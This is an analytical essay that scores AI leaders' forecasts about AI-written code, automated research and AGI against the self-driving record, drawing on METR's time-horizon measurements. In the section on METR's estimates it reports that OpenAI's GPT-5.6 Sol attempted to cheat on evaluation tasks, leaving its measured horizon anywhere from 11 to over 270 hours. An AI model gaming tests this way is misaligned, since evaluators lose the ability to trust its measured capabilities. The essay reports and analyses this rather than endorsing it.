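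*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined those statements about seven months after the original forecast. Redwood charitably scored the claim as one about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the lines of merged code across the company, and near 90 percent on a minority of teams. Merged code is code that engineers have added to a shared codebase that colleagues use or that might reach customers. Including single-use scripts would bring the total closer to 90 percent, but few people have those in mind when they ask how much code an engineer has written.

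Redwood's 50 percent is an estimate based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, but Anthropic's own later figures suggest Redwood was right that the forecast missed.

| Whose code, and how counted | AI's share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged lines, estimated by Redwood Research | About 50% | Oct 2025 |
| Anthropic, company-wide, according to a spokesperson | 70–90% | Jan 2026 |
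| Anthropic, lines merged to production | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments, according to its leaders | 90% or more | By mid-2026 |
| Most other businesses | 20–40% | Jan 2026 |

The figure for May 2026 deserves the most weight because Anthropic explained how it was calculated. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the figure is probably too low, because its system for crediting Claude misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and other tools automatically generated some of the uncredited lines. Suppose that out of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, other tools generated 8 and people typed 10. Claude's share would be 82 percent of the total but 89 percent of the lines written by Claude or people. So Anthropic may have been close to 90 percent by May 2026, about eight months after Amodei's deadline.

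Insiders can be a poor source even for figures about their own company. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's spokesperson gave Nolan the lower range in the table for the same article. Neither was necessarily lying, since Cherny hadn't written any code by hand for more than two months and may have generalized from the people around him.

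When Patel brought the subject up in February 2026, Amodei said the prediction had come true "at least at some places." He said he had made it eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven. He also complained that people had misunderstood him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer software engineers, whereas he considered writing 90 percent of the lines "a very weak criterion." He described a series of harder tests, from writing all of the lines, to doing 90 percent of an engineer's whole job, to doing all of it.

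Amodei is right that the share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of how useful it is. He estimated that coding models gave an overall speedup of around 5 percent when his deadline passed and 15 to 20 percent in early 2026. Redwood similarly notes that AI can easily produce a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. But Amodei chose the measure himself, in an answer about people's jobs. If the criterion was that weak, missing it is a worse sign for the harder forecasts.

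Redwood estimates that the forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true at Anthropic, rather than the three to six Amodei predicted. That error is far smaller than any in Musk's early self-driving forecasts. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei wouldn't plainly admit the miss, and it concluded that people should put little trust in his offhand remarks, even about simple facts at his own company. It trusts precise statements in Anthropic's formal documents much more. It also praised him for making a short-term prediction at all, since leaders who see colleagues punished for specific forecasts will stop making them.

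### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced two goals for automating OpenAI's own research: an intern-level AI assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. He warned at the time that OpenAI might totally fail to meet them.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first milestone, an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to pursue. This is a fair use of the word "intern", since a human intern wouldn't be expected to do more.

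OpenAI's evidence is weaker than its announcement. The company sorted researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them, and found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed a human to step in at least once. The need for help rose with difficulty, and the definition covers tasks that take a few days, several times as long as those in that group.

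Human intervention can range from answering a small question to rescuing a failed experiment, and human interns get both kinds of help. An agent that needs one hint a day could still save a researcher most of the day's work, but it couldn't be left unsupervised. The difference between that agent and one that needs no help is much the same as between a Tesla with a safety monitor in the passenger seat and one without.

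OpenAI's way of counting successes could also overstate its agents' success rate. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In research, those are likely to include many of the hard ones. It may take weeks to find out whether an analysis was sound, much longer than to check whether a bug fix works.

The announcement's other numbers are impressive, but they aren't evidence that the goal was met. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization. As eWeek points out, that measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that they had more computing power. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced.

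Only OpenAI can currently check the claim, because it holds the requests, the records of the agents' work and the classifier. It says its measurements are preliminary. An outside evaluator could settle the matter fairly easily with a random sample of multi-day tasks, a count of the interventions and outside researchers to grade the results. Until someone does that, the fair score is "met, according to OpenAI." The company's account deserves some credence because it also published the unflattering intervention figure.

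OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is still open and will be harder to judge. OpenAI now describes the researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to further progress in AI. If an intern that needs help with half of its successful day-long tasks met the first goal, a researcher that needs frequent human help could meet this one. Anyone who plans to rely on the date should ask OpenAI well before 2028 how much help the system can receive and still meet the goal.

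### Dates still ahead

Several other forecasts fall due within weeks or months, and the rest run as far as 2036.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Hedge | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Jun 2025 | Systems that can figure out novel insights | "Likely" | Dec 2026 | Probably met |
| Amodei, Feb 2026 | Anthropic's revenue growth slows somewhat from tenfold a year | "Guess" | Dec 2026 | Looks too cautious |
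| Amodei, Jan 2026 | AI does most or all of software engineering from start to finish | "May" | Jan 2027 | "Most" is arguable, "all" unlikely |
| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | Powerful AI, at Nobel level across most disciplines | None | Early 2027 | Doubtful |
| Musk, Aug 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | None | Dec 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI, Oct 2025 | An automated AI researcher | A goal | Mar 2028 | Open |
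| Legg, Oct 2023 | AGI | 50% chance | Dec 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, Feb 2026 | Trillions of dollars in AI revenue | "Hard for me to see" otherwise | Dec 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis, Jan 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities that people have | 50% chance | Dec 2030 | Open |
| Amodei, Nov 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness are "relics of the past" | "I think" | Nov 2036 | Open |

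Altman's forecast about novel insights comes from his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. The best support for it comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, but it still seems fair to call the agents' methods new.

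Veja's *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer "dominar o mundo"*, an opinion column in a Brazilian magazine, says that Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. A proof checked by mathematicians would confirm Altman's forecast beyond dispute, but a columnist's claim can't replace that check.

Amodei's forecast of Anthropic's revenue has so far been too cautious. He told Patel that revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years and guessed that the curve "bends somewhat this year." The company began 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion. At the old pace it would have reached roughly $42 billion by the middle of August, but its third-quarter revenue works out at $67 billion a year. He could still be right if revenue ends the year below the $100 billion rate that a full tenfold increase requires. Like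 the forecasts that were too early, his guess concerned his own company less than a year ahead, and having good information hasn't yet made it accurate.

He has been less consistent about software engineering. According to Nolan, he said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of the job. A few weeks later he told Patel that end-to-end coding was one or two years away.

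Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI matters most, but Amodei no longer seems to expect such systems on time. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House to expect them in late 2026 or early 2027. That same month, Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations a later range of two, three or "maybe four years," with 70 to 80 percent confidence. Anthropic gave the government the bolder date, whereas Tesla's engineers were more modest with officials than Musk was with the public. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for only another year or two, which points to mid-2027 to mid-2028.

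Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports that Amodei's medical forecast is from a video that Anthropic released on November 10 as part of its roadshow, the presentations that a company gives investors before it sells shares. The safe harbor doesn't cover the forecast, though the words "I think" should help the defense if anyone sues. The forecast also fits badly with what Amodei told Patel in February, because a disease is hardly a relic while people still die of it for lack of an existing drug. He stressed then how long it takes to get a treatment to everybody, and gave the example of polio, which persists in remote places decades after the invention of a vaccine.

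### When the definition moves

A speaker can also meet a deadline by changing what the words mean. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported on December 3, 2026, that many chief executives now suggest AGI has already arrived. Most of the AGI forecasts in the table came true early if those executives are right, but if they are wrong, they have only relabeled existing technology. Either way, an AGI forecast without a definition can't be scored, and the only sensible response is to ask the speaker what would count as AGI.

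Forecasts are hard to score when the date or the milestone is vague. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038. He also wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Factory robots have done that since the 1960s, so he must have meant something more, but he didn't say what.

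Musk's forecasts are hard to score because he keeps changing what he compares AI with. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported that claim in July. Five weeks later, Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline*. The two forecasts are consistent if the July one compared AI with all of humanity combined. If it compared AI with a single person, he moved his date more than three years earlier.

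Amodei has done the most to rule out a convenient redefinition. His term "powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), which compares it to a country of geniuses in a data center. He told Patel in February 2026 that if such a thing existed, "everyone in Washington would know it," and that it clearly didn't exist yet. This test is imprecise but demanding, and Anthropic could not easily claim next spring that powerful AI had arrived on schedule if the rest of the world hadn't noticed.

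### Whose dates keep moving

The deadline-movement ratio used for Tesla, which is near 1 when a goal always stays equally far off, requires several forecasts of roughly the same thing. Musk, Amodei, Hassabis and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who still works there, have each made at least three such forecasts, but Altman and Zuckerberg haven't. When a speaker gave a range, the figures below use its midpoint.

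| Forecasts compared | Deadline moved | Time between forecasts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: smarter than any one human (Apr 2024) to anything digital (Aug 2026) | 24 months | 28 months | 0.86 |
| Musk: the same, starting from July 2020 | 29 months | 73 months | 0.40 |
| Musk: smarter than all humans combined (Apr 2024 to Jan 2026) | 21 months | 21 months | 1.0 |
| Powerful AI: Amodei's think-tank talk (Mar 2025) to his essay (Jun 2026) | −3 months | 15 months | −0.2 |
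| Powerful AI: Anthropic's letter to the White House (Mar 2025) to Amodei's essay (Jun 2026) | 12 months | 15 months | 0.8 |
| Legg: AGI by 2028 (Dec 2011 to Dec 2025) | 0 months | 168 months | 0 |

Musk's AI dates have recently receded almost as fast as his self-driving ones, which scored 0.89. His newer claim is limited to digital work and is more specific about it, so Marcus is slightly unfair to say that all Musk did was quietly push the date back from 2025 to 2027. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or by the end of 2027 at the latest. By September, according to *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), his early date was the end of 2027 and his latest was 2028. In 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity in "five years", and he gave the same interval at Davos.

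The two ratios for powerful AI differ only because they start from different statements made in the same month, so a critic can show the deadline receding by starting with the White House letter, and a defender can show it getting slightly closer by starting with the talk. Some critics start instead with Amodei's 2023 interview, in which he also said "two or three years." That gives a ratio of about 0.65, but it compares an hour of good conversation, which AI has already achieved, with Nobel-level research. Over his whole career, his predicted dates have moved much closer. In 2007 he told a friend that superintelligence would arrive by 2040, according to a New York Times report relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. He had no company to promote then, and 2040 was so far off that he risked nothing by naming it.

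Hassabis's forecasts are too loose for the ratio to mean much. In May 2023 he said AGI could be a few years away, "maybe within a decade." In April 2025 he said it was five to ten years away, and in January 2026 he gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of the decade. Between the first two forecasts, his latest date moved from 2033 to 2035, a delay about as long as the time that had passed. If the midpoint of five to ten years counts as an even chance, his date for an even chance then moved almost two years earlier over the next nine months.

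Legg is the clearest contrast with Musk. In December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his forecast of human-level AI unchanged. His probability distribution had a mode (the most likely date) of 2025, a mean (the average) of 2028, and a long tail of later dates, as forecasts of difficult projects should. The distribution was log-normal, which implies a roughly 40 percent chance of success by the end of 2025 and a 50 percent chance by about 2027. In October 2023 he told Patel there was a 50 percent chance by 2028, and he repeated that date in December 2025.

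A shorter version of Keenable's list includes Legg among the people whose AI deadlines passed unmet, with a note that he gave a most-likely estimate, not a promise. Counting him as wrong is a mistake, because in 2011 he thought AGI would more likely than not come after 2025, and it did not come before then.

In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI smarter than a person was 20 months away, and in August 2026 he predicted that it was 16 months away. Legg's forecast has stayed at 2028 while the time remaining has fallen from about 16 years to two, as it should when a forecaster learns nothing that changes the date. Legg also has a fairly modest goal, a "minimal AGI" that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. Hassabis, at the same company, has a definition that requires every ability of the human mind, including those of its greatest scientists. That difference probably explains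 much of the gap between Legg's forecast of 2028 and Hassabis's of 2030.

A date that never moves isn't necessarily a good one, since a forecaster who ignores all evidence would also score zero. Legg's forecast will look very good if minimal AGI arrives in the next two years. If it doesn't, he won't simply have been wrong, because he gave it only an even chance. But he will have to name a new date for the first time in at least 17 years, and readers will learn a lot about how he makes forecasts from how far ahead he puts it.

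## Testing whether the self-driving record applies to AGI

The comparison with self-driving is an argument by analogy. Company leaders forecast driverless cars years too early, and AGI resembles driverless cars, so AI leaders are probably forecasting AGI too early as well. The long list of missed dates supports the first premise. The second premise depends on why the cars were late, since only some of the causes also affect AI.

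### What AI shares with self-driving

Self-driving and AGI both have loosely defined goals and leaders who benefit from predicting early dates. Musk has lately pushed back his AI deadlines almost as fast as his self-driving ones. That is a good reason to discount his AI forecasts, but it is weak evidence about forecasters like Legg, whose date hasn't moved since 2011.

In both fields, impressive demonstrations also come well before a product that people can leave unsupervised. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* summarizes OpenAI's latest figures on its own research staff. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That is fast progress, but the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks. Results also varied a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding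 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the software that runs finished models.

OpenAI also found that work could look finished and still need substantial correction. A researcher who can't tell which half of the results are wrong has to check them all, just as a driver using Tesla's Full Self-Driving has to keep watching the road.

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and said his experience with cars had influenced his timelines. He thinks one mistake in serious software can do as much harm as one on the road, since it might expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. If he is right, AI agents face the same slow work of adding each nine of reliability that self-driving cars did.

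### Driving as a lower bound on general intelligence

Brooks made the bolder argument in 2019 that AGI can't arrive before cars that can drive anywhere. He reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car, but a machine could also drive one without general intelligence. He took Urmson's "30 to 50 years" as the forecast for cars that can drive anywhere, so AGI would come no earlier than about 2049 to 2069.

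Brooks expected AGI to arrive much later than self-driving cars, which he considered a very low bound. When 18 people gave dates for AGI in a book by Martin Ford, the average was 2099, and Brooks said 2200. He later wished he had said 2300.

Brooks argued that AGI includes the ability to drive on ordinary roads, so any delay in achieving that ability must also delay AGI. Several readers objected that cities could speed up driverless cars by modifying their roads. Brooks agreed that they probably would, but said this didn't affect his argument, which was only about ordinary roads.

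The logic is valid if AGI includes driving. Hassabis's definition presumably includes it, since it requires every ability of the human mind. Musk's forecast is of AI that can do anything digital, which leaves out driving, and such a system could badly surprise an investor or a government even if it couldn't drive.

Brooks's dates are the weaker part of the argument. Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years was for driverless cars to spread across the country, not for their first appearance. It also assumes that human engineers will do the work. If AGI arrived in 2030, it might solve driving soon afterwards. The estimate therefore can't prove that AGI won't come first, because it already assumes so.

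Brooks also assumed that driving was easy compared with most of what people do with their minds. Results from 2026 count heavily against that. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. That makes the claim much stronger than an ordinary announcement, though mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Mowshowitz's account is second-hand, but AI's progress in software is also evidence against Brooks's assumption. Agents were doing hours of research programming in a year when driverless taxis still couldn't leave their mapped zones.

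Researchers have known for decades that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for computers, and the reverse, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. Humans evolved to see and react quickly, so driving feels simple to them, while few can do advanced mathematics. The date when driverless cars arrive is therefore weak evidence of when AI will do a particular kind of office work.

Brooks's argument about reliability was stronger. When a reader offered him a ride in a Tesla to show him how good Autopilot was, he answered that a car's average performance doesn't show how it handles rare cases, and that rare cases were delaying deployment. An AI that proves theorems could also fail in rare cases when nobody is checking its work.

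### Why digital work may be easier to make dependable

Christiano, who lost his bets on self-driving, warned in 2023 against learning too much from that one example. Driving is unusual even among human jobs because most of it is easy and success depends on avoiding mistakes in rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests, reread their code and try again.

Retrying helps a lot when something can recognize a correct answer. An agent that succeeds on half of its independent attempts has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five, and a test can pick out the version that works. A self-driving car doesn't have this advantage, because it can't retry a left turn it has misjudged.

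Real agents gain less than this from retries because their failures aren't independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries help only with the mixed third, so they could raise the agent's success rate to about two thirds at most. But the tasks it always gets right are a little like the streets inside Waymo's zone, because a company that can identify them in advance can let the agent do them unsupervised.

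Some work also has no quick test of success. METR included such tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy for coding and mathematics but much harder for choosing a research direction.

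AI companies can also run their models on much larger computers than carmakers can. A car has to carry its computer and power it from the battery. A computer drawing 36 watts, roughly what Tesla's self-driving chip has used, consumes less than 1 percent of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery in ten hours of driving. If power use rose in proportion to size, a computer ten times as large would use 6 or 7 percent, and one a hundred times as large would use about two thirds. An AI company can run a much bigger model in a data center and let it spend an hour on one question, although it still has to pay for the electricity, and a bigger model isn't automatically more dependable.

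Perhaps the biggest difference is that AI models can help build better AI models, whereas a self-driving car contributes only data to the design of its successor. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this effect. They reported on November 5 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use.

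The public can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. But according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of it.

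METR's visit also illustrated why outsiders should measure how much AI speeds up a developer's work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

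### What METR's time horizon shows about reliability

Outsiders can follow AI's progress more closely than they could follow Waymo's or Tesla's, because anyone with access to a model can test it. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long experts take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than the experts.

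The length of task that the best models could complete with 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recently about every four. That is fast, but 50 percent is a very low standard for anything that has to work unsupervised. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026 that a graph requiring only 50 percent success doesn't measure reliability.

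Raising the standard shortens the horizon dramatically. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR obtains both numbers by fitting a curve to the model's results:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

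Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that *k* is about 0.58. Extending the same curve gives rough estimates of the horizon at higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
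| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Extrapolated here |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Extrapolated here |

The last row is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a single faulty task could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as those at lower reliability.

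Even so, a model whose horizon doubles every four months doesn't become reliable quickly. Cutting the odds of failure on a task of fixed length to a tenth requires *h* to grow by a factor of 10^(1/*k*). For a curve shaped like Opus 4.5's, that is about 51-fold, which takes 23 months at that rate. With the average steepness METR has found across models, it is about 14-fold, which takes 15 months. Karpathy thought each such improvement had taken Tesla 20 to 30 months. If the curve holds at high success rates, which nobody has tested, software agents are becoming more reliable only somewhat faster than Tesla's cars did while he worked there.

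METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used reports from Tesla owners to estimate how long Full Self-Driving could go before a driver had to take over. That time had doubled about every 20 months, while AI time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. At Tesla's rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, much longer than Karpathy remembered. The data are poor because owners may switch the system on only where they trust it. Waymo was probably far ahead but didn't publish the numbers METR needed. The comparison supports the view that AI is improving faster than self-driving did, though the difference in reliability is probably smaller than the difference in doubling times.

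METR's time-horizon estimates for the leading models of early and mid-2026 are too uncertain to settle whether the self-driving record applies to AGI. METR tested these models on 228 tasks, but The Decoder reports that only five were meant to take 16 hours or more, so few tasks were hard enough to show the limits of a model that solved most of them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

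Cheating made the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less reliable. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 when it counted them as successes. It doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues still say AI's research-related abilities are getting harder to measure.

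METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

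Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that even a steady trend would mislead people if it were measured on the wrong tasks. Unlike typical office work, the tasks in METR's original suite have clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no other people, and rarely penalize mistakes.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents do much worse on real research tasks than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous and impossible requests. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each task, and someone who knew the project could be up to ten times as fast. But Naam estimates that the task lengths projected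 from newer models' test scores are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's, so timing alone doesn't explain the gap. He also finds that the gap is widening.

### When outside experts expect AGI

In 2023, Christiano noted another difference between the two fields. The three people he had asked who worked on self-driving cars thought his 2016 forecast was crazily optimistic, but the AGI researchers he most respected thought his 30 percent chance of transformative AI by July 2033 was too low. By transformative AI he meant systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. If companies missed their self-driving dates because executives were more optimistic than their engineers, AGI dates may deserve more trust, since many AGI engineers are optimistic too.

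The contrast is real but less decisive than it looks. Christiano himself chose which researchers counted as respected. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it, and they may be paid in shares. Some self-driving engineers were too optimistic as well, including Urmson when he ran Google's project.

Christiano has since become far more alarmed. In November 2026, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of a government being overthrown. Mother Jones describes a date that early as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. It also notes that these people form a small circle, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

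Larger groups give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Two questions about AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, have each attracted about 1,800 or more people. The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates after METR's report on Anthropic, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

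| Forecasters | Asked | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | AI outperforms a top-10-percent professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Jul 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test and school mathematics | Aug 2028 |
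| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Jul 2026 | Harder tests, including a robot that can assemble a model car | Oct 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They gave that an 80 percent chance, so their answers together imply only about a 40 percent chance of that happening by 2050.

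Much of the spread comes from the definitions. In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The two should be nearly the same, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents hadn't thought hard about either date, or that they imagined a test when they read "task" and a workplace when they read "occupation."

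Timing explains some of the rest, because the institute's panel and the Metaculus users answered before METR's November report. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, moved his median for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027 largely because of that report. His number is more recent, which may be a reason to prefer it, but a forecast that moves three years because of one heavily redacted report could easily move back.

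Outside forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI test results would improve. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark scores suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is not known for cautious forecasts, had given the recent acceleration about a 4 percent chance.

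On real work, by contrast, forecasts have been too optimistic. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, agents could by now handle software tasks that would take a person months. Naam says the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks agents can do by a factor of more than 100, though *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real ones might differ. An outsider can therefore underestimate how well AI will do on benchmarks and, in the same year, overestimate how well it will do real work.

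### From capability to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this gap will persist. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, somebody has to build a dependable product around it, and organizations have to change how they work in order to use it. Each step has its own delays, and better models don't remove them. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models did poorly on the open-ended tasks in METR's November results. He welcomed the tasks but told MIT Technology Review that researchers needed to do much more of this work, according to Newsroom America.

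Software development offers some support for their view. In early 2026, AI wrote a much smaller share of the code at most businesses than at Anthropic, even though those businesses could buy much the same models. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) argues that a new record on METR's benchmark won't by itself persuade American companies to let agents work unsupervised.

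One reason to doubt that the self-driving record applies to AGI is that AI has spread much faster than electricity or driverless cars. A new customer needs only an internet connection, with no power lines to install and no city to map. Anthropic's revenue grew several-fold within 2026, and customers wouldn't have paid that much for technology with no practical use. But most of that spending is on tools that people supervise, so it is weaker evidence of how soon companies will remove the supervisor.

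The AI Futures Project's more radical reply is that an AI company doesn't have to wait for banks and hospitals to reorganize, because it can use its models on its own research. If those models took over the research, they might produce much better models while the rest of the economy was still adapting to the old ones. METR's report makes this more plausible than it was a year ago, although OpenAI's agents still need help with more than half of the tasks that take a few hours.

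Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about banks and hospitals even if the AI Futures Project is right about AI laboratories. Their forecasts conflict mainly over whether a laboratory can make a lot of progress without relying on the outside world. Some research needs factories, patients or many months of waiting, and a faster model can't speed up those parts much.

### Which AI forecasts the comparison fits

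The self-driving record is least useful for forecasts of test scores. A benchmark has fixed questions and automatic scoring, and nobody gets hurt when a model fails. Developers can also train models directly for the kind of questions it contains. Outsiders who discounted such forecasts in 2025 and 2026 because of missed self-driving deadlines would usually have underestimated the scores.

The self-driving comparison fits forecasts of supervised use a little better. Driver assistance reached the public years before driverless cars did, and programming agents have similarly become common while people still check their work. AI leaders' forecasts of supervised use have also been too early, but by months. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was much further off elsewhere than at his own company, so it matters whose use a forecast covers.

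The self-driving record applies best to AI working unsupervised in jobs where mistakes are serious and hard to notice. Self-driving companies took a long time to remove the person who catches errors, and agents that succeed at half of their longer tasks are far from ready for that step in most jobs. Formal proofs are an exception because a computer can check them completely. AI will probably work unsupervised early where its output can be checked easily and thoroughly, and much later in work such as managing people or treating patients.

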